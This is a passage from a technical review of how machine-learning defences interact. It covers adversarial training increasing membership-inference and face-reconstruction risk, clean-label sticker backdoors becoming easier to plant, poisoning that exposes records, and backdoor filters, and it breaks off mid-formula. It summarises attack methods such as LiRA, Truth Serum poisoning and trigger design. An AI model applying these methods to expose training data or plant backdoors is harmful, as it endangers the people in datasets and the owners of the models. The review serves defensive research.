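# Unintended interactions among machine-learning defences and the risks they create

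## Attacks, defences and the ways they interact

Developers can train an image classifier to classify pictures correctly even after someone has slightly altered them. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that this training also made it easier to infer which pictures were in the model's training data.

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. During training, a developer runs the model on records with known answers and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Most research on this subject studies classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return a label, often with a probability for each possible label. Each way a model can fail or be attacked is a risk, and most defences target one risk at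 a time. But a defence usually alters the model or its training data, and this can raise or lower other risks or weaken another defence. These side effects are called unintended interactions.

### What attackers see and do

An evasion attack makes a trained model err by slightly changing its input, without interfering with its training. The changed input is called an adversarial example. An attacker with "white-box" access can see all the model's parameters and calculate which small change to each pixel of an image raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the image in that direction, pulling it back if it differs too much from the original. An attacker with "black-box" access sees only the model's answers, and may have to craft the image against a stand-in model and hope that it also fools the real one. The counterpart for a language model is the jailbreak,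 a prompt worded to get past the safeguards against harmful output.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or, in federated learning, with the updates that participants send in to train a shared model. An attacker who only wants the model to perform badly needs to do nothing more. To use a backdoor, the attacker first plants training examples that carry a trigger pattern and a chosen label, and later gives the trained model an input with the trigger. The model behaves normally on clean inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

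In the remaining attacks, the attacker wants information. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, usually with its correct label, and queries the model to work out whether that record was in the training data. The answer can itself be damaging. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, as in an example from Song and colleagues, then anyone whose record was in the training data was a patient there. In data reconstruction, the attacker starts without the record and tries to recover it from the model's outputs, internal activations, gradients or parameters. Generative models sometimes make this easy by reproducing training text or images outright. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model and trains a copy on its answers, without seeing the original's parameters.

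*SoK*, a survey of unintended interactions by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), adds attribute inference (working out a sensitive field, such as someone's race) and distribution inference (working out a property of the whole training set, such as its ratio of women to men). It also includes discriminatory behaviour, a risk that needs no attacker, in which a model's accuracy or errors differ between groups.

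### The basic defences

Adversarial training, the defence in the opening example, means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists evasion. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x is an input with correct label y, L is the loss and E is the average over records. The perturbation budget r limits how far the altered input x′ may lie from x; for images it usually caps the change to any single pixel. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted alteration that does the most harm to each picture, and the outer part chooses parameters that keep the loss low on those altered pictures. In practice, PGD does the inner search, and ordinary training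 on the altered pictures does the rest. PGD finds a bad alteration but not provably the worst one, so the protection is empirical, whereas certified methods compute an upper limit on the loss within the budget. The protection from PGD training is also partial. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attacks.

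Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the common (ε, δ) version. A randomised training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

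With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. With ε = 1, it can multiply that probability by up to about 2.7. A nonzero δ allows for some failure of the stricter guarantee given by δ = 0, and should preferably be less than one divided by the number of records. The privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees the model's parameters and controls all the other training data.

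The usual way to obtain the guarantee for a neural network is DP-SGD, a modification of the ordinary training loop. At each step the developer's program does the following:

1. Draw a random group of records, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record, that is, the direction and strength with which this record alone would push the parameters.
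3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and divide by the intended group size.
5. Move the parameters a small step against the result.

Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. A "privacy accountant" tracks the privacy loss over the whole run and reports it as ε and δ. These values depend on the accounting method as well as the training. For one setting with 10,000 steps and the same noise, the best earlier method gave an ε of about 9.34, while the accountant that Abadi and colleagues introduced gave about 1.26 because it used a better proof.

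Several other defences recur in the literature. Outlier removal deletes suspicious training records because they may be poisoned. Group fairness requires predictions or errors to be similar across groups such as sexes or ethnicities, and developers can impose it on the data, the training objective or the finished predictions. An ownership watermark is a behaviour that an owner plants in a model or dataset to recognise stolen copies later. With a fingerprint, the owner instead identifies a trait that the finished model already has and looks for it in the suspect model.

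### Overfitting and memorisation

Two properties of trained models come up again and again in explanations of why these defences disturb one another. Overfitting is the gap between performance on training data and performance on unseen data:

overfitting = average loss on unseen data − average loss on training data

Researchers often report it as a difference in accuracy instead. A model that gets 100% of its training pictures right and 92% of new ones has a gap of 8 points. This is a fact about the whole dataset. Memorisation concerns a single record. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure it for record i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

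mem(i) = Pr[model trained on all the data labels xᵢ as yᵢ] − Pr[model trained without record i labels xᵢ as yᵢ]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the random starting parameters. A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because the record was in the training data. A typical photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the model can learn to recognise it from the other cat photographs. Feldman had argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that accurate learning may need such memorisation, since the data contain too few examples similar to rare and atypical cases for a model to learn them any other way.

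Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models on random 70% subsets of the data and, for each record, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random, so preventing memorisation can reduce accuracy.

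A model can have a gap between its training and test accuracy without memorising its training data, and vice versa. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 sharp photographs of cats and dogs. The model labels all of them correctly, and would still label each one correctly if that photograph had been left out of training, so every memorisation score is 1 − 1 = 0. If users then send in blurry photographs and the model labels 80% of them correctly, there is a 20-point gap with no memorisation.

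Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 medical records, of which 9,990 are ordinary and 10 are very odd, and gets them all right. Without a given odd record in its training data, it would get that record right only 10% of the time, so each odd record has a memorisation score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If one in a thousand new patients is equally odd, and the model gets all the ordinary ones right, its accuracy on new patients is 99.91%. The model has memorised ten people's records, but its accuracy is only 0.09 percentage points lower on new patients than on the training data, a gap that developers would not normally call overfitting.

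The second example leaves a tiny gap because average memorisation roughly equals the gap in accuracy when new records come from the same source as the training records. The two are roughly equal because a record left out of training is itself a new record. Overfitting and memorisation can be cleanly separated only if the sources differ. Duddu and colleagues separated them using synthetic data and a small neural network. Noise in the test data alone gave overfitting without memorisation, and noise in the training data alone gave the reverse.

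### Scoring membership inference

In the standard test for membership inference, a referee flips a coin to choose between a training record and a fresh one, then asks the attacker which it was. The simplest measure of an attack is its accuracy on this balanced set of records, where blind guessing scores 50%.

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) rescaled attack accuracy as membership advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If an attacker says "member" for 60% of members and 40% of non-members, the accuracy is 60% and the advantage is 0.2. They also proved that differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the advantage to e^ε − 1. For ε = 0.1, this bound is a low 0.105. For ε = 1, it is 1.72, which rules out nothing because an advantage can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that large values of ε protect people, though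 they may do so in practice.

Both measures are averages, and averages can be badly misleading about privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Their accuracy is identical, but in a population of a million, the first attacker can be certain about a thousand people, while the second learns almost nothing about anyone.

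Real attacks show the same problem. A simple one labels a record a member of the training set when the model's loss on it is low. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack was 60% accurate, but it identified 0% of members when the threshold was set so that only 0.1% of non-members were wrongly labelled. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They also developed the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), in which the attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the target record and some without, fits a bell curve to the losses in each group, and checks which curve better matches the real model's loss. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

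This measure also has limits. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that members are rarely half the population. Suppose an attack flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members. Among 100,000 records, half of them members, it flags 2,500 members and 50 non-members, so 98% of the flagged records are members. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 are members, it flags 50 members and 99 non-members, so most of the flagged records are not members. Jebreel and colleagues also found that ordinary precautions against overfitting weakened LiRA considerably, and that the set of records it flagged at extremely low false-positive rates changed a good deal from one training run to the next. A claim that a defence raises membership risk therefore depends partly on how carefully the researchers trained the undefended model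 used for comparison.

### Three kinds of interaction

*Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), from the research group SSG, distinguishes three kinds of interaction, including cross-risk effects and conflicts. A cross-risk effect occurs when a defence against one risk raises a different risk, as in the opening example, or lowers it. A conflict occurs when one defence makes another less effective, though each may work well alone. For instance, an outlier filter might delete the odd records that an owner added to the training data as a watermark.

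Attacks can also strengthen other attacks. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed how poisoning can expose somebody else's record. Its simplest case is a classifier that labels a picture by majority vote among its nearest neighbours in the training data, say five. The attacker plants four copies of the target picture, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, plus a barely altered fifth picture with the same wrong label. If the target was in the training data, it joins the four copies and the right label wins three to two. If it wasn't, the altered picture takes the fifth place and the wrong label wins. The attacker therefore needs only one query to tell whether the target was in the training data. The attack is less reliable on neural networks, but eight poisoned examples in CIFAR-10 still raised the share of members identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive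 rate of 0.1%.

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this collusion when separate attackers coordinate it. SSG also classes it as an unintended interaction, but the attackers intend it and it can happen without any defence. The term "unintended interaction" is more useful if it covers only cross-risk effects and conflicts.

Cross-risk effects and conflicts differ from the familiar loss of accuracy that defences cause. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the noise in DP-SGD often degrades performance significantly, and Duddu and colleagues also report accuracy losses for adversarial training, outlier removal, watermarking and fairness constraints. A developer can see these losses in any routine test, but can detect a cross-risk effect only by running an attack the defence was not designed to stop, and a conflict only by testing both defences together.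 An accuracy loss is also a cross-risk effect if it falls unequally on different groups, such as two points for the majority and fifteen for a minority, because unequal treatment of groups is a risk in its own right.

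## Adversarial training and membership inference

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its predictions stable when training images are slightly altered, but much of this stability does not carry over to new images. An attacker can therefore look for training images by checking where the model's predictions are unusually stable.

Song and colleagues measured this leak on three image collections. From Yale Face, which contains greyscale photographs of 38 people under different lighting, they used 1,900 pictures for training. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 small greyscale training pictures of clothes and shoes, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training pictures. For each collection they compared an undefended model with models trained to resist evasion using six defences. Three were empirical: standard PGD training, a version that penalises large alterations instead of forbidding them,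 and a version that penalises differences between the model's outputs for the original and altered pictures. The other three were certified defences, which train the model to lower the calculated upper limit on its loss.

### How the attack works

In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a picture was in the training set if the model's probability for the correct label exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues' attacker first uses PGD to find an adversarial perturbation of the picture, then applies a threshold to the correct label's probability on the perturbed version. Against a certified model, the attacker can instead use the worst-case probability that the certification method calculates.

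The PGD step needs white-box access to compute gradients, and a rough but not exact idea of the perturbation budget. Against a Yale Face model trained with a budget of 8/255 (8 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale), the attack worked best at 9/255. Song and colleagues chose whichever threshold gave the highest accuracy, so their results describe a well-informed attacker. The table gives the accuracy of their best attack in each case.

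| Training data | Undefended model | PGD adversarial training | Most exposed certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | not tested on the full set |

On balanced data, membership advantage is twice the attack accuracy, minus one. For CIFAR-10 it rises from 2 × 0.574 − 1 = 0.148 to 2 × 0.757 − 1 = 0.514, a factor of about 3.5. PGD training also raised attack accuracy from 55.4% to 60.1% on a model that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone motion data.

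The attacker's gain from white-box access varies widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who saw only the model's probabilities for unaltered pictures reached 74.9%, so altering the pictures with PGD added less than a point. On Fashion-MNIST, the same black-box attacker scored 58.3% against the PGD-trained model, barely more than against the undefended one. Only an attacker who could craft alterations could exploit almost all of the extra leakage on that dataset.

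### Why robustness reveals members

To classify a training picture correctly under every permitted alteration, a model has to fit all the altered versions as well as the original. A large network can do this by shaping its decision boundary around the particular training pictures, without learning a rule that protects new pictures equally well.

On CIFAR-10, the undefended model labelled 100% of its training pictures and 95% of new ones correctly. With PGD training, these figures became almost 100% and 87%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 13. When Song and colleagues altered the pictures, the PGD-trained model still labelled 96% of the training pictures correctly but only 47% of the new ones, a gap of 49 points.

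This second gap is enough to produce nearly all of the leak. An attacker who guesses "member" when the model classifies the altered picture correctly, and "non-member" otherwise, is right for 96.1% of members and 53.4% of non-members, an overall accuracy of 74.7%. The best threshold on the model's probabilities added only one percentage point.

Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the gap under attack, and not just ordinary overfitting, is responsible. They trained CIFAR-10 models with different shares of the training pictures adversarially altered. As that share rose from half to three quarters to all, the gap under attack grew from 33 to 43 to 49 points, and the accuracy of the best membership inference attack rose from 67.2% to 72.2% to 75.7%. Accuracy on unaltered new pictures stayed at about 87%, so a growing gap on ordinary pictures can't explain the increase.

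They also retrained the models with ten training pictures removed at a time, covering 60 pictures in all. Leaving a picture out changed the robust model's confidence on it more than it changed the undefended model's. Such a change is close to the definition of memorisation, so the result suggests that the robust model memorised more, though 60 pictures is a small sample.

With a larger perturbation budget, the model must fit a larger neighbourhood around each training example. On CIFAR-10, membership inference accuracy was 66.5% for a budget of 2/255, 72.4% for 4/255 and 75.7% for 8/255. Even the 2/255 budget, which allows only barely visible changes, raised attack accuracy by nine percentage points over the undefended model.

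Greater capacity, which roughly means a larger network, also makes membership inference more accurate. Song and colleagues compare adversarial training to adding "virtual training points" around each real one. A small network can't fit them all, so its behaviour differs less between training pictures and other pictures. When Song and colleagues made the network wider, both its accuracy on altered training pictures and the attack's accuracy went up.

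In the table, the certified Fashion-MNIST models leaked less than the undefended one because they fit their training data poorly. They classified only 75% to 90% of their own training pictures correctly, and a model that fits this badly reveals little about the data it was trained on. Song and colleagues write that all six defences increased membership risk, but for the certified defences this is true on Yale Face and not on Fashion-MNIST. The certified Fashion-MNIST models were also less useful, with 74% to 86% accuracy on new pictures compared with 92% for the undefended model.

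To check this explanation, Song and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to a fifth of its size, so that a certified model could fit it. Attack accuracy was 71.5% on the undefended model and rose to 78.5% on the certified one as they increased the perturbation budget to 0.75/255. Beyond 1/255 the certified model fitted its training images less well, and by 1.5/255 attack accuracy had fallen to 72.7%.

### More data and other remedies

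If the leak comes from a failure to generalise, more training data should reduce it. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, worked this out exactly for an artificial problem with two classes. Each record is a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve with spread σ, whose average is μ for one class and −μ for the other. The model is a weighted sum of the numbers, with a cap on the weights. With n training records and a perturbation budget of r, the overfitting gaps in average loss are:

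ordinary gap = (K/√n) × e^(−nμ²/2σ²)

robust gap = (K/√n) × [e^(−n(μ−r)²/2σ²) + e^(−n(μ+r)²/2σ²) − e^(−nμ²/2σ²)]

K is the same constant in both. As n grows, both gaps shrink to zero, and in that limit average losses don't distinguish members from non-members. But the gaps can shrink at very different rates. If μ = σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the formulas give a robust gap about 42 times as large as the ordinary one with 10 training records. With 40 records, the robust gap falls to about an eightieth of its earlier size, and the ordinary gap shrinks far more.

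Ordinary training only has to determine whether the average of each number is above or below zero. Adversarial training in effect moves the dividing line from zero to r, which is closer to the true average, so the result depends more on which records happened to be in the training data.

Hayes also proved that adversarial training can reduce overfitting, so the trade-off is not inevitable. In his model, this happens for every n when r = 2μ. The result offers limited reassurance, because a change of 2μ can turn a typical record of one class into a typical record of the other. A classifier should not ignore such a change, and Hayes agrees that the altered record should not be called an "adversarial example".

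His experiments on CIFAR-10 used an ordinary perturbation budget of 8/255. With training sets of 200 to 500 images, the robust models resisted membership inference better than undefended ones. With larger sets, attack accuracy fell for both, but faster for the undefended models, and on the full dataset the robust models leaked more. A developer who collects more data can therefore expect less leakage, but shouldn't expect the extra leakage from adversarial training to disappear.

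Another option is to improve the generalisation of robustness directly. Song and colleagues tried a penalty that pushes the model's raw scores for original and altered pictures towards the same average and spread. For the PGD-trained Fashion-MNIST model, the penalty raised accuracy on altered new pictures from 68% to 79% and lowered the accuracy of the membership inference attack from 64.5% to 51.5%. The attack was 57.1% accurate against the undefended model, so in this case the developer gained both robustness and privacy. However, accuracy on unaltered new pictures fell from 91% to 87%. Accuracy on the training pictures also fell, from almost 100% to 89%, so part of the benefit probably came from a poorer fit. The penalty helped less on Yale Face, where attack accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1% and the membership advantage was still more than twice that of the undefended model.

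Early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its data too closely, should help for the same reason. Hayes cites a finding by Rice, Wong and Kolter that early stopping reduces overfitting in adversarial training, but they measured errors on adversarially altered images, not membership inference.

A less demanding measure is temperature scaling, in which the developer divides the model's raw scores by a number T greater than 1 before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the model's confidence without changing the predicted labels, and Song and colleagues found that it made their attacks less accurate. The protection is weak because an attacker who receives the full list of probabilities and can guess T can undo the division, and one with white-box access can read the raw scores directly.

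### The risk to individual records

Song and colleagues report only average attack accuracy, not how many members an attacker could identify with few false accusations. This difference matters for the attack that guesses "member" whenever the model classifies an altered picture correctly, which catches 96% of members but also flags 47% of non-members. If 100 out of 10,000 candidate pictures were in the training data, the attacker would flag about 96 of them and about 4,600 non-members, so only 2% of the accusations would be correct.

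A stricter threshold might identify some members with near certainty, or none at all. LiRA, which compares shadow models trained with and without a particular record, could show which, but there seems to be no published LiRA test of adversarially trained models at low false-positive rates. The retraining experiment gives some reason to expect that LiRA would succeed, because the robust model depended more on single records and LiRA exploits that dependence.

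Hayes's theory can't fill the gap because it assumes that no single record has much influence on the model, which excludes the unusual records most at risk. He also used one loss threshold for all records because a separate threshold for each changed attack accuracy by less than half a percentage point. LiRA's later success at low false-positive rates came from such per-record comparisons, which suggests that the simplification was less harmless than it looked at the time.

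The missing test would take a lot of computation. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) notes that LiRA needs many shadow models and detailed knowledge of how the developer trained the target. Adversarial training makes each shadow model much slower to produce, because a ten-step PGD search adds about ten gradient calculations to every training step. The software already exists in *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a library that contains both PGD training and LiRA and can report the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

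*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) proposes estimating LiRA's success from the target model's losses on its training and test data, without shadow models. This may let a developer assess a robust model in minutes, though users who want to know the worst case would still want to check the estimate against the real attack.

Jebreel and Sánchez reported in 2026 that LiRA is weak against carefully trained models, which makes it harder to guess how much adversarial training affects membership leakage. Transfer learning, in which a developer starts from a model already trained on other data, also weakened the attack, and neither precaution made the model less useful. Song and colleagues compared an undefended CIFAR-10 model that fitted its training data perfectly with a robust one that fitted it almost perfectly. More careful training might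 make both leak less, and could widen or narrow the difference between them. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that LiRA still ranked records meaningfully by risk, even where the small set it flagged was unstable. A ranking would be enough to show whether adversarial training endangers the same records as ordinary training or different ones.

### Reconstructing faces from robust models

In model inversion, a form of data reconstruction, the attacker tries to produce a recognisable picture that represents a whole class, such as the face of one person a face-recognition model can identify.

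Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, found that adversarial training made model inversion attacks feasible on CIFAR-10 models. The basic attack changes an image's pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence that it shows, say, a horse. With an ordinary model, the search tends to end in a meaningless pattern that the model confidently labels as a horse. Adversarial training removes many of these false solutions, so the search is more likely to end in something that looks like a horse.

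Modern attacks on face-recognition models use white-box access to the target model and an image generator that already produces realistic faces. The attacker adjusts the generator's input until the target model assigns high confidence to the chosen person. The result is then scored by whether a separate classifier identifies the face as that person.

The choice of grader can reverse the apparent effect of adversarial training on privacy. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked models trained on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. The usual grader recognised the right person in 82% of reconstructions from the undefended model and 68% of those from an adversarially trained one, which suggests that adversarial training protects people. A grader that had undergone adversarial training recognised the right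 person in 46% and 93% of the same pictures, respectively.

Smith and colleagues don't treat either grader as ground truth. They suspect that the usual one misses visible facial structure, but a robust grader might favour robust models because both rely on similar features. A third measure, the distance between the reconstruction and real photographs according to another face-recognition network, is also inconclusive. By this measure, the robust model's reconstructions were closer to the real faces under the standard attack, but the undefended model's were closer under Smith and colleagues' improved attack. Human judgements would be more convincing than any of these measures.

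Better evidence for a link comes from doing the reverse of adversarial training. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, trained a model to rely on patterns that predict identity but are invisible to people, which made it easier to fool. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. Smith and colleagues later attacked a model of this kind with their improved methods and did hardly any better. Several other defences against inversion lost much of their apparent protection against these methods.

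Torp and colleagues argue that visible, robust features, not memorisation, make faces reconstructable. In one experiment they shuffled the labels of a face collection at random, so that a model could fit them only by memorising. The model predicted 99.6% of the training labels correctly but only 0.1% of the labels for new images. Inversion failed, which is not very surprising because each shuffled "person" was a random mixture of people with no common face to find. But an attacker who knew the shuffled labels could have told members from non-members almost perfectly by checking whether the model predicted them, so resistance to inversion is no evidence of resistance to membership inference.

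A remedy for one of these privacy risks may likewise leave the other in place. Better generalisation of robustness narrows the gap that membership inference exploits, but the model still relies on visible features. If Torp and colleagues are right, an attacker might be unable to tell which photographs a robust model was trained on, yet still learn from the model what the people in them look like. These experiments don't bear on model extraction, which an attacker can do without the training data.

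## Adversarial training and backdoors

If an attacker can tamper with the training data, adversarial training can make a backdoor much easier to plant. It can also prevent the backdoor, depending on the trigger and the alterations made during training.

### Backdoors in robust image classifiers

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu planted backdoors in ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers, using the datasets MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The trigger was a small sticker in the bottom right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet.

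The attacker put the sticker only on training pictures that already belonged to the target class, the class the attacker wanted the model to predict whenever the sticker appeared. This is a "clean-label" attack because all the labels stayed correct. In a "dirty-label" attack, the attacker puts the trigger (here, the sticker) on pictures of other classes and changes their labels to the target class. Clean-label poisons are harder to spot, but they usually work less well because the model can learn the class from the rest of the picture and ignore the trigger.

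The table shows the results when 5% of the training pictures were poisoned. Backdoor success is the share of stickered test pictures that the model wrongly assigned to the target class.

| Training data | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Accuracy on adversarial examples after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 48.9% |
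| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 18.4% |

The ordinary models got almost none of the adversarial examples right. Adversarial training made the models more accurate on these examples in all three datasets, but it also made the backdoor more effective.

A poisoning rate of 5% is high. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so 5% of the pictures is half of the target class, which a reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, called "not very realistic". But with only 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned, adversarial training still raised backdoor success from 15.2% to 88.9%. At the 5% rate, it raised the success of even a one-pixel sticker from 31.1% to 69.8%. A form of adversarial training that needs less computation, because it searches for the harmful alteration in a single step, had a smaller effect, raising success on ImageNet from 3.9% to 18.8%.

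Weng and colleagues also tested a certified defence, which raised the backdoor's success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4% while the model still classified 97.5% of clean images correctly.

Some results are harder to attribute to robustness. Adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network, without adversarial training, raised backdoor success from 64.1% to 99.6% and gave no protection against evasion. On MNIST, backdoor success was only 20.8% with both denoising layers and adversarial training, compared with 67.2% with adversarial training alone. Network design can therefore greatly increase or reduce backdoor risk.

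### Why the trigger survives

Ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, but a small alteration can erase or reverse them. Adversarial training makes these patterns unreliable, so the model has to depend more on features that survive the alterations, such as the outline of an animal. A sticker also survives, because PGD with a budget of 8/255 can shift each pixel only slightly, while a sticker can change it by many times that amount. If the sticker appears on many pictures of one class and on no others, it becomes one of the most dependable clues to the label.

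Weng and colleagues support this explanation with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction. On an ImageNet example, the robust model's map matched human-recognisable features more closely than the ordinary model's did. One reviewer objected that a single example was weak support, and still called the analysis of causes "too preliminary" after Weng and colleagues replied.

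The NeurIPS meta-review proposed the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features, so they tend to pick up triggers that consistently occur with one class. This fits the evidence better, because Weng and colleagues report no dirty-label attack on a robust model. Dirty-label attacks using the sticker trigger already succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against ordinary models, so adversarial training could hardly have increased their success rate.

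Another of their triggers switches off the blue channel in a small region. Weng and colleagues describe it as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This result can still fit the explanation, because switching off a colour can change a pixel's value by far more than 8/255. The trigger may be subtle to people but well outside the range of alterations that the model learns to ignore.

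### Detecting and removing the backdoor

Developers can try to filter out poisoned pictures before the final training run. Weng and colleagues tested two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, which train a preliminary network and look for pictures that produce unusual internal activations. Both did badly against the clean-label attack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. When the attacker poisoned 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the training data, poisoned pictures made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, respectively. They made up 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the pictures that the spectral filter removed, so the filter did hardly better than deleting pictures from that class at random. At the highest poisoning rate, the backdoor still worked 97.1% of the time after filtering.

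Weng and colleagues compared these results with dirty-label attacks on ordinary models, where the filters mostly did much better. Because both the labels and the training method differed, the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training made the filters fail. A frog labelled as a truck is likely to stand out among trucks however the developer trains the model. Establishing a conflict between the two defences would require running the same attack with and without adversarial training.

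With the clustering filter, backdoor success on ImageNet fell from 65.4% to 11.9%. This may not mean that the filter worked, because the share of genuine target-class pictures that the model recognised also fell, from 38% to 8%. Weng and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed so many clean pictures of this class that the model rarely predicted it.

Repairing the finished model worked better. Neural Cleanse searches a model for a possible trigger, then retrains the model to ignore it. Against a complex watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, this reduced backdoor success from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinary model and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the robust one. The comparison again mixes dirty and clean labels, but Weng and colleagues also found that the search could at least roughly recover the trigger from a robust ImageNet model. This may happen for the same reason that model inversion succeeds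 on robust models, which is that the search is less likely to end in a meaningless pattern.

### Matching the training to the trigger

If a trigger survives because the training alterations can't disrupt it, alterations that can should weaken the backdoor. Gao, Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes (*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, 2022). They used alterations with the usual cap on the change to each pixel, and also "spatial" alterations, which move pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

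Spatial adversarial training worked well against patch triggers, holding backdoor success to 3.0% for a 3-by-3 checkerboard on CIFAR-10, probably because moving the pixels distorts the checkerboard. Adversarial training that capped the change to each pixel failed against the same trigger at moderate caps, and backdoor success was still 100% at a cap of 12/255.

The results reversed for a trigger that covered the whole picture, a faint image of Hello Kitty blended into the photograph. Training with a per-pixel budget of 4/255 cut backdoor success from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. The overlay changes each pixel only slightly, so a model that learns to ignore small pixel changes can also learn to ignore the overlay.

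Gao and colleagues call Weng and colleagues' findings "incomplete" for ignoring the size of the budget. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, raising the per-pixel budget to 16/255 reduced the checkerboard's success to nearly zero, though accuracy on clean pictures also fell to about 70%. But a larger budget does not reliably stop backdoors. Weng and colleagues' supplement does include a CIFAR-10 model trained with a budget of 16/255, and the backdoor succeeded against it 100% of the time. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and Gao and colleagues only 0.5%, which may explain the difference, although the networks and triggers also differed.

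Defenders usually don't know what a backdoor's trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial and per-pixel alterations in adversarial training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average backdoor success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy also fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate was 5.5%, though one whole-image trigger still worked 22.9% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 points.

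An attack designed with adversarial training in mind succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time against models with no defence.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) later introduced a stronger attack, Grond, whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 networks much more resistant to PGD but did not reduce the backdoor's success. Adversarial training therefore does not necessarily protect against a backdoor, even when the trigger resembles the alterations used in training.

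*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) sums up earlier experiments as showing that robust models "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks". The evidence is strongest for clean-label stickers and per-pixel adversarial training, and it does not support a rule for all triggers.

### Poisons that lower accuracy

Some attackers only want to make a model perform badly, not to plant a backdoor. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a "delusive attack", in which the attacker slightly alters training pictures but leaves their correct labels in place. With ordinary training, the model learns misleading patterns from the altered pictures and then does badly on clean pictures, which lack those patterns.

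Tao and colleagues proved that if the attacker moves no picture further than the defender's perturbation budget, then for any classifier

average loss on clean data ≤ average adversarial loss on poisoned data

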